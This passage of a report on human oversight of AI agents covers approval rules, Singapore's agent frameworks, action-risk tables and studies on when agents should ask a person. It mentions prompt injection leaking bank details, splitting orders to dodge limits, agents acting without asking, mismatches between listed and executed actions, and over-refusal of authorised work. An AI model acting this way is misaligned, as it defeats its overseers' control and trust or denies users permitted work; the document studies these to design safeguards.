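American law starts from the same position. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and Ohio's version allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

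The uniform act's rule on errors mainly protects humans. Someone who types the wrong quantity into a seller's automated shop can cancel if the shop gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if they report it promptly and don't keep the benefit of the goods. This protection gives sellers a legal reason to show a confirmation page, but it doesn't cover a buyer whose agent made the mistake while dealing with another agent. That buyer can withdraw if the two companies had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the buyer followed it, and the supplier didn't but would have caught the error by doing so. Otherwise the buyer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps the party that made the mistake.

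So these rules don't require a person in the loop, but they make it expensive to go without one. Under them, the purchasing department can protect itself by agreeing with each supplier that an order above 1,000 valves counts as the company's only once a named employee has confirmed it. Under Article 7, that procedure would determine whether the order for 5,000 was the company's. Signed mandates in payment protocols can record similar limits. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for such contracts, drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL, although the European Law Institute had not yet approved the draft of May 2026.

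### Singapore's guidance for agents

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. It recommends that organisations require human approval at important checkpoints and suggests four kinds:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as deleting data for good, sending messages or making payments.
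- **Unusual behaviour**, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits that users set themselves**, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Applied literally, the second kind would stop the purchasing agent at every payment and email, although IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. One of IMDA's case studies shows how Dayos, an automation firm, reconciled the two. It scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

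IMDA also says that the system should refuse an action that needs approval if the human supervisor is unreachable. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the reviewer may have to write down a reason for the decision.

The framework recommends auditing the reviewers as well. Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad requests there were. If one invoice in a thousand is false, a perfect reviewer rejects 0.1% of invoices, almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything. Separate tests of reviewers can tell the two apart.

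In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a technical model for financial firms called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with banks and technology companies. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes its main element as a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Fintech News Singapore reports that software at this checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and authority, along with the institution's controls and risk thresholds. It then approves the action, rejects it, sends it to a human, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records the proposed action, the rules that applied and the outcome.

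SAFR doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In one version, a gateway intercepts the agent's calls to outside systems, so they are checked even if the model doesn't ask first, at least on the routes the gateway covers. Although the authority's name is on the cover, Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank doesn't break any rule by ignoring it.

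### Approval that an agent can outgrow

Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents, drawn from research, official frameworks and the practice of large developers. The eighth is that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with these controls. The ninth requires explanations that people can understand, and companies that use agents should decide which consequential decisions to flag as they happen.

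The tenth principle, on human oversight, is that people should decide at defined points, because they cannot approve every step of long and complex tasks. These points depend on the risk, the sensitivity of the action and whether it can be reversed. Agents do not get autonomy by default, but the company can relax the approval requirements for an agent that demonstrates reliability.

This is sensible, but it depends heavily on what "demonstrates" means. Suppose an accountant checks 300 of the purchasing agent's payments and finds no false invoices. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (3 divided by 300, at 95% confidence). To show a rate below one in a thousand, the accountant would need about 3,000 clean payments. Even then, the record covers only past invoices, and a fraudster who learns that the company no longer reviews payments below €5,000 will send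 invoices for €4,900.

The record may also be out of date. The same report warns, in its seventh principle, that an agent which accumulates memory and outside information may stop behaving as it did when the company tested it. A company that relaxes its approval rules should therefore keep checking samples and be ready to tighten the rules again, particularly after a change of model or supplier.

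### A company's own rule

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds. The code is company policy and gives users and regulators no legal rights. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways that humans can understand. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* adds that a model may not widen a task beyond what people have authorised. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if it can complete it only by breaking the code.

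For the purchasing agent, this would mean leaving an invoice unpaid if it could pay only by bypassing the approval rule. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and a model may behave differently. When Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet using it in training. NDTV Profit notes that the company calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that written objectives cannot ensure alignment. WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a revised version, due before the end of the year, will guide model development from 2027. Until a harness enforces the same limits, the code offers a company less protection than an ordinary block on the payment tool.

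### Do oversight mandates protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argues that many of them do harm. The evidence suggested that people cannot do what most of these policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's poor advice, override its good advice and struggle to tell which is which. The policies can also lead an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its errors. When errors get through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

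In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist of technology Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Public discussion afterwards focused much more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

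Similarly, if the purchasing employee approves forty invoices and one is false, the log will show the employee's name and the time of approval. It may not show that the approval prompt left out the delivery records, or that the company expected all forty to be processed by Friday. Better logging can make it easier to blame the wrong person unless the log also records what the reviewer saw.

Defenders of the mandates reply that the better ones already assume people are fallible. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine, and Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for training and supporting them. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concedes that people are unreliable overseers and proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, with safeguards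 such as limited mandates, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

Another defence is that a reviewer can be useful without catching many errors. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a human checkpoint is not enough by itself, but may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. The GDPR's right to contest a decision has a similar value, because it lets a rejected applicant put their case to someone with the power to change the outcome, whatever share of errors that person catches on average.

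This second defence works for people who are subject to a decision, but hardly at all for payments. Paying an invoice doesn't call for a fair hearing, so a reviewer who never catches a false one adds little beyond a record of who approved it. Green's alternative is a better guide for agents that make payments. It would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on either. The AI Act stops short of that. It requires competent overseers but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. It does place the legal duties on the provider and the deployer, which answers part of Elish's concern, although nothing in Article 14 prevents an employer from disciplining the employee who approved the action.

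## Deciding which actions need a person

The law seldom requires anyone to approve what a purchasing agent does, so the company has to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval. The agent may pay false invoices that nobody has looked at if the company chooses too few, but requiring too many approvals leads to approval fatigue. The company can sort the agent's actions by the harm they could do, then check whether each review is worth its cost.

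### Sorting the actions

The sorting starts with a list of every tool the agent can use, including those nobody expects it to need. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change anything, whether the change is reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or send the request to a person.

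But a single tool can do both harmless and harmful things. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this, but deleting it permanently can't be undone. Both actions can be calls to the same tool with one setting changed. The list should therefore contain actions, such as "pay an invoice to a known account", and not just tools.

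For each action, the company then considers whether anyone can undo it, how much it could cost, whether it affects people outside the company, what sensitive data it involves and how likely the agent is to get it wrong.

Reversibility takes the most care. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) divide actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further step leads to an acceptable result at a known cost, like cancelling an order for a fee. They suggest that an agent act freely when an action has no effect and notify someone after a restorable one. For compensable actions, it should ask first or stay within a pre-approved budget. It should always ask before an action that is hard to recover from, and never take an irreversible one on its own authority.

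Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if an undo command exists, someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email that mentions a price to a supplier fails the last test, because the supplier still knows the price after the email is deleted. Undoing an action can also do new damage. When the researchers restored a file from a saved copy after a colleague had edited it, they erased the colleague's edits in every trial.

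IMDA notes that a change is harder to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Its framework also lists conditions that make mistakes more likely, including complex tasks, freedom to choose the steps, and contact with outside systems that may contain hostile instructions. These help a company estimate the agent's uncertainty without having to ask the agent. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

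| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible loss | Effect on outsiders | Sensitive data | Agent's uncertainty | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' mail and invoices | Nothing to undo | None by itself | None | Prices, bank details | Low | Allow |
| Draft an order | Yes | None until it goes out | None | Prices | Low | Allow |
| Reorder a usual part for up to €500 | Usually, on the same day | Up to €500 | Supplier packs the goods | Little | Low | Allow, up to a daily total |
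| Order a new part or spend over €500 | Sometimes, for a fee | The whole order | Supplier may buy material | Little | Medium: it may misread a quantity | Ask |
| Email a supplier in its own words | No | May commit the company to buy | Supplier may act on it | May reveal other suppliers' prices | Medium | Ask |
| Pay an invoice to a known account | Rarely | The whole payment | Supplier receives money | Bank details | Low if order and delivery match | Ask |
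| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes, but not payments already sent | Every later payment | The real supplier goes unpaid | Bank details | High: fraudsters send such requests | Forbid |
| Delete order records | Only from a backup | Evidence in a dispute | None at first | Order history | Low | Forbid |

The list needs a default for actions it leaves out. Waghmare and Sufi treat any call their software doesn't recognise as irreversible. This is sensible because if someone forgets to list a tool, the result is an extra prompt rather than a payment nobody sees.

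Careful people will still sort some actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools and put 62% of them under "no effect" and 21% under "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI, he agreed with the draft on only 75 and chose a stricter class for 67. The labels that come with tools are not a safe substitute for classifying them. Among the 481 tools whose labels the researchers could compare with the draft, 20 had labels that would let an agent proceed where the draft called for approval, and 41 had labels that called for approval where the draft would let the agent proceed. The draft may be wrong in some of these cases, so the purchasing department should have someone who knows the work check each row.

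Forbidding every action that is hard to undo can stop an agent from doing its job, although it would be simpler. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an action and scores the action by the weakest step. The tested version refused every action that scored below 0.80, without referring it to a person. Across six models and three simulated customer-service jobs, the gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations. It helped four weaker models with airline bookings, but in a retail job it cut one stronger model's score from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some refusals may have been worthwhile. Still, a purchasing agent that could never pay an invoice would be of little use. Forbidding it to change a supplier's bank account is more practical, because such changes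 are rare and an employee can make them by hand after telephoning the supplier.

### When a review is worth its cost

Marking an action "ask" makes sense only if the review prevents more loss than it causes. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this kind of reasoning to software that interrupts its users. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility, or average value to the user.

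This produces two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked the user between the two, and acted above the upper one. The thresholds depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should be surer before it opens one.

The same approach gives a rule for a single action by the purchasing agent. It uses six quantities:

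- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes through
- c, the cost of one review
- d, the catch rate
- f, the wrongful refusal rate
- D, the cost of a wrongful refusal, such as a lost discount

(Here c is a cost, whereas in the off-switch example it was the catch rate. That example also treated the employee's time as free.)

Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With one, it always pays c, loses L when the reviewer misses a harmful action, and loses D when the reviewer refuses a harmless one. The average total is

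c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × D

Review pays when this total is smaller than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × D

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs in time and mistaken refusals.

Suppose the agent is about to pay a British supplier's invoice for £5,000. The chance that the invoice is false is 0.2%, and a review takes £2 of the employee's time. Without a review, the expected loss is 0.002 × £5,000 = £10. If the employee never refuses a genuine invoice, the review saves more than it costs when d × £10 is more than £2, so the catch rate, d, has to exceed 20%.

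Experiments in other settings have found catch rates of 13.6% and 75.8%. These rates fall on either side of the 20% threshold, though they don't predict how well an employee would check invoices. The table shows the net gain per invoice at each rate, first with no wrongful refusals and then with 5% of genuine invoices refused. A wrongful refusal might cost £40 if someone has to sort out a late payment, or £200 if the company loses a discount.

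| Catch rate | Loss prevented | Net gain, no wrongful refusals | Net gain, 5% refused at £40 each | Net gain, 5% refused at £200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | £1.36 | −£0.64 | −£2.64 | −£10.62 |
| 75.8% | £7.58 | £5.58 | £3.58 | −£4.40 |

At the lower catch rate, the company would do better to skip the review even if the employee never refused a genuine invoice. At the higher rate, the review is clearly worthwhile unless wrongful refusals are expensive. To decide whether to review its payments, a department therefore needs to know how good its reviewers are as well as how large the payments are.

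A review that costs more than it saves when applied to every invoice may still save money on some of them. If 5% of the invoices with a new account number are false, even the reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate prevents an average loss of £34 per invoice in that group. The department could let the agent pay routine invoices and ask a person only about those with a warning sign, as long as ordinary software can detect the sign reliably.

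Whether a review is worth the reviewer's time also depends on what else they have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that can put questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a fact, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept, and can either search old records for it or ask the person. While the person answers one agent, the others have to wait.

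Because of this, the right order can change when a new question arrives. In one of their examples, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B's agent probably won't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, since a successful search leaves the person free for the third task. Scoring each task's priority separately can't give the right order in all such cases.

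Wang and colleagues designed a policy for when to ask a person that accounts for how much each question delays the others. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. They also had language models carry out purchasing tasks, with ten sets of tasks in each condition. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the policy reduced the cost by 11% to 27% compared with always asking. It didn't reduce the cost when the person was always available and searching had a high cost. Someone who supervises ten agents therefore can't treat the cost of a review as roughly fixed, as an employee with one agent can.

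### What the rule misses

The rule applies to one action at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, it may read a supplier's bank details, which the table allows, and then open a web page with those details in the address, passing them to whoever runs the site. Hidden instructions in a supplier's message could lead it to do this.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard against such sequences on 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained planted instructions of this kind. They could link the attack to a particular action in 29 of the runs where it succeeded. A rule that requires confirmation before any change would have paused 18 of these actions. Their guard, which also tracks what the agent has read and then requires confirmation before the agent contacts any destination that isn't on an approved list, would have paused all 29. In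 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have paused 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

That is a small burden, but the evidence is narrow. The runs came from a single older model, and all 11 additional catches depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak. The replay also couldn't show whether people would have refused the actions when asked. For orders, the daily total in the table serves a similar purpose. Without it, the agent could avoid having to ask by splitting a €5,000 order into eleven smaller ones.

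The rule also handles rare catastrophes badly, because it works with averages. Suppose there is a one in two million chance that a payment empties the company's account of £2 million. The expected loss is £1, which is less than the £2 review, so under the rule nobody should review the payment. But if losing the £2 million would bankrupt the company, it has good reason to care more about this risk than about an ordinary loss of £1. Asking a person to review each payment wouldn't help much, since few people stay alert for something that happens once in two million payments. A spending limit at the bank is a better safeguard because it caps the loss however likely the failure is.

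Companies also rarely know p precisely. The accountant's 300 clean payments, for example, were consistent with a rate as high as 1%. At that rate, even a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would prevent an average loss of £6.80 per £2 review. If the true rate is 0.02%, the expected loss is £1 and even a perfect reviewer isn't worth paying for. The department can't tell from the 300 payments which of these situations it is in.

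It is usually safer for the department to begin by asking for a review, and it can ask less often as it gathers evidence. If 1% of invoices are false and the reviewer catches 75.8% of them, skipping the review costs almost £36 per invoice. An unnecessary review costs at most £2, as long as the reviewer rarely rejects genuine invoices. Estimates don't have to be exact to be useful. When Wang and colleagues gave their policy wrong probabilities, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, although in the worst case it was about 10% higher.

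### Can the agent tell when it is unsure?

An agent could supply p itself by reporting how confident it is about each invoice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent with accurate confidence should hand a decision to a person when

confidence < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

This single-action rule assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. For the £5,000 invoice, the confidence threshold is 1 − 2/5,000, or 99.96%, so the agent would have to distinguish being 99.9% sure from being 99.97% sure. The threshold falls to about 99.95% if the reviewer catches 75.8% of errors, and to about 99.7% if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

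The eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were far less precise than this. The researchers gave them decisions whose real outcomes were known, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let it act or hand the decision over. The accuracy at which a model handed over half of its decisions ranged from about 53% to more than 100%, so some models would hand over most decisions even if they were always right. Two models from the same company, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, differed by 38 percentage points in this threshold. Without the accuracy figures, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of cases.

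Prompting and training can fix some of this. In a test where an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when the prompt included the costs and the model could reason for longer. Another model, trained to write out the calculation, was right in almost every case, even with a type of decision it had not seen in training. But it needed a figure for the accuracy of its predictions. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. A purchasing department seldom has such a figure for a particular invoice. The training also only covered errors that cost up to 50 times as much as a review, while an error on the £5,000 invoice would cost 2,500 times as much.

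Agents also fail to notice when they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), leading models completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4% to 24% when researchers withheld some of it and the models had to decide whether to ask. Most often they didn't ask and delivered plausible work based on a wrong belief. Training improved one smaller model's judgement about when to ask, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks.

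An agent needs more than an accurate measure of its own confidence to decide when to ask a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best policy for handing over a decision depends not only on the model's uncertainty but also on how well the person would do and the burden of asking. If the employee knows no more about a new supplier than the agent does, asking them achieves little. The survey adds that a warning has to come while recovery is still possible, so doubts that arise after the agent has paid the supplier are of little use.

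Pochampally tested whether models take into account the considerations in the purchasing agent's table. Ten models judged proposed actions in pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models, although this may be what users care about, as with the students who wanted to read their email before it went out. The scenarios for each feature came from only three basic situations, and some pairs differed in more than one way, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

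Every model was less likely to stop and ask a person when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. If a company tests an agent by asking "should you check with someone before doing this?", the agent may therefore say yes but still go ahead without checking when it does the task.

Models do much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models a written policy that determined the right decision, and they followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. General instructions may not be enough. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) told models to ask only about materially risky actions, such as those that were external, destructive, costly or hard to reverse. According to Pochampally, the models in that benchmark held back authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

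It makes sense, then, to give the agent the finished table, with its amounts and named actions, and to have other software enforce it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing an agent's limits and approval points into a specification that separate software applies to each interaction. The agent's doubts are still useful, since they may reveal a problem that nobody put in the table. The agent should be able to add a question to the employee's list when it is unsure, but it should never remove one because it is confident.

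## Choosing when the agent pauses and building the pause

If a rule marks payments as "ask", someone still has to decide when the agent should ask. With forty invoices due on Friday, the purchasing employee could approve the agent's plan in the morning, each payment as it comes up, or the finished batch in the evening. The employee can still change everything in the morning, but the agent hasn't opened the invoices yet. The trace contains all the details by evening, but the agent has already made the payments.

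| Moment | What the person can still change | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The whole course of action | One careful reading, perhaps some editing | The plan looks sound but leaves out the problem, or the agent departs from it |
| Approval prompt for one action | That action | An interruption each time, while the agent waits | Approval fatigue, or harm spread over several harmless-looking steps |
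| Question from the agent | A choice the agent has not yet made | A short interruption | The agent guesses instead of asking |
| Handing over the controls | Whatever the person does by hand, such as typing a password | The person has to be there at that moment | The person types into a false page, or the agent misuses the account after login |
| Live watching with a stop button | Anything the agent has not yet done | Constant attention | The person looks away, or stops the agent too late |
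| Review of a finished batch | What someone can still undo, and the settings for next time | One sitting, plus any repairs | The harm is permanent, or later steps have built on the error |

Products usually offer several of these controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Of these, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules. None relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

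### Approving the plan

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, but doesn't start until the user approves its plan. It first asks about anything unclear in the request, then lists the steps of its plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for a different plan or accept the one shown. If the agent gets stuck and needs a new plan, it has to ask for approval again.

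Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. They often edited the plan, usually to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known. But some asked for a change during the run and then had to approve the revised plan, which they found excessive.

Letting people edit the agent's plan helps when the plan is wrong but can make results worse when it is right. In the experiment by He and colleagues, one task was to buy euros and then sell dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions into a single step, but its software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. For another task, setting alarms, the agent's plan was perfect. Results were correct 89% to 95% of the time when people had to accept the plan and 75% to 82% of the time when they could edit it.

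People were also poor at telling flawed plans from good ones. Three of the six tasks came with flawed plans, and between 79% and 97% of the people who saw these plans unedited said they trusted them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so today's plans should contain fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, since a better model also writes more convincing plans.

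Developers who use coding agents every day nevertheless put a lot of work into plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that they focus their supervision on planning so that they can supervise less later. Some have the agent interview them about missing details. Others give the same task to several agents and look for differences between the plans, which can expose a weak assumption. They also write down what the agent should leave alone. For the purchasing agent, this might be "don't pay any supplier that we added this month". However, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, found mixed opinions about writing plans with agents.

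A plan becomes risky when people treat it as a record of what happened. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. When reviewing finished work, some developers relied on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and judged the code by the plan's quality. The researchers cite five people for this habit, so it may be less common than the paper's emphasis suggests. They see the habit as a necessary adaptation by busy people rather than laziness.

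Agents don't always carry out the actions they list. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people supervised real agents, and the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In a travel task, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

An approved plan is much safer if the software running the agent can enforce it. The software can't check individual payments against a plan that says only "Pay this week's invoices". If the plan lists forty invoice numbers, with the account and amount for each, the software can refuse a forty-first payment or a changed account. A detailed plan also gives the reviewer something definite to examine, and people may examine plans more critically than single requests. In one experiment, reviewers refused 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests.

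### Prompts, questions and handovers during the task

Magentic-UI uses two stages to decide when to ask a person for approval. Its developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling a page is always reversible, so the agent does it without asking, but it must ask before uploading a file, which is always irreversible. Clicking a button could open a menu or place an order, so a separate model then checks each click to decide whether it needs approval.

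Four of the twelve participants said payments should require a prompt, and one said the same of sending emails. Half saw no need for a prompt before the agent added an item to a shopping cart. Some also wanted a third answer besides yes and no. An employee who agrees with a payment but wants it to go out on Monday would need one too. The simplest solution is to let the reviewer change the date and treat the result as a new request.

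Asking users to approve every step quickly produces too many prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of them. Users can avoid them by clicking "always allow", but each click expands the agent's permissions, and the systems offer no systematic way to narrow them again.

A question from the agent burdens the user less than a prompt because it comes only when the agent lacks something. Mozannar and colleagues tested how useful a user's help could be on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of problems that require browsing, reading files and some calculation. A second language model played the user. It commented on the plan, answered the agent's questions and supplied a final answer if the agent didn't give one.

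| Who helped the agent | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A more capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| An equally capable model with inside knowledge of the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The jump from 30.3% to 51.9% is impressive for so few questions, but the questions can't account for all of it, because the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks. It had access to a plan that a person had written for solving each task, which few real users would have. Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound because a real user can step in at any time, but a real user may also be unavailable. The experiment gives an idea of what a well-informed helper could add, but little evidence of what an ordinary employee would.

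Developers can change when an agent asks questions by editing its instructions. Magentic-UI's agent had instructions to do its best without the user before asking for help. Several participants wanted more questions when a request was vague, and two preferred to get them all at once. It makes sense for the purchasing agent to collect its questions about invoices as it reads them and send the employee one list.

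In a handover, the person performs the step instead of deciding on it. Magentic-UI lets the user take control at any moment by clicking into the agent's browser. This suits passwords and card numbers, although participants disagreed about these. Some wanted the agent to know their passwords, while others wanted full control. Many browser agents see the page through regular screenshots, so the software has to stop taking them while the person types. A handover protects the password but not the account, because once the employee has logged in to the bank and given the browser back, the agent can do whatever the bank's website allows unless a separate rule holds each payment.

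### Checkpoints in a long task

An agent can also stop at intervals to ask whether its work so far is right, which is different from asking permission for a risky action. These check-ins were rare in the nine systems that Zhou and colleagues tried. Those agents mostly ran to the end and paused only when they could not continue, for example because they had no password. Seven of the eight people in the first study disliked checking only at the end.

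Those people followed a common pattern. They looked at the final result, and if it was wrong they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. Then they told the agent how to fix it, and the agent redid everything from that step onwards. Zhou and colleagues turned the pattern into a formula for the expected time to finish a task. If the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes at step j, the time is

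T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + explain + redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m between the two checks. T* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program works backwards from the last step, where there is always a check, and finds the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

A check in the middle of a task can save time. In the researchers' shopping task, the agent needed eight steps and got each one right 87.5% of the time, so it completed all eight correctly in about 34% of attempts. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. With a single check at the end, the agent has to redo 3.4 steps on average in the first round of repairs, which takes 68 seconds. With another check after step four, it redoes 2.2 steps, which takes 44 seconds. The extra check therefore saves time if the person can do it in less than 24 seconds,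 and that limit rises if the check also makes the error quicker to find.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person worked both with the calculated checkpoints and with a single check at the end.

| | Change in total time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.5% (from 265 to 229 seconds) |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
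| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints, and most said these did not disrupt their work. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 developers experienced with coding agents and found similar preferences. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

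The time saved depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, a far higher rate than a company would tolerate today. If the agent in the shopping task got each step right 99% of the time, the check after step four would save only about 3 seconds of rework, which is less time than most people need to read it. So checkpoints that exist to save time will disappear as agents improve.

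The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so it doesn't apply to irreversible actions such as payments. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

The purchasing department can use both ideas by placing its checkpoint just before anything becomes permanent. The agent reads all forty invoices, matches them to orders and deliveries, and prepares the payments without sending them. The employee then reviews the batch in one sitting, after the agent has found out what it can. Some suppliers will wait a few hours longer, and forty payments on one screen can tire a reviewer, but this is better than forty separate interruptions or a review on Friday evening.

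### Watching, and reviewing afterwards

Few people watch an agent for long. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this was partly because small tasks finish quickly and leave little to watch. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, one agent let people take control at any time, but six of the eight participants said this left them unsure when to look.

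Stepping in doesn't always help either. Two of the developers found redirecting an agent that had gone wrong inefficient and unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Four of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to an earlier step, change it and rerun the task from there. Starting again and going back both require software that has saved the agent's earlier states.

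The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. It suits code, because they can test a change and discard it before it reaches customers. But each correction by the agent may alter other parts of the program, so they have to read everything again. People may also notice an error and leave it alone. One Magentic-UI participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and thought five was probably enough. Another realised that the agent was taking an aquarium's ticket prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. For payments, reviewing a finished batch is mainly useful for improving the rules.

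### The sequence from request to result

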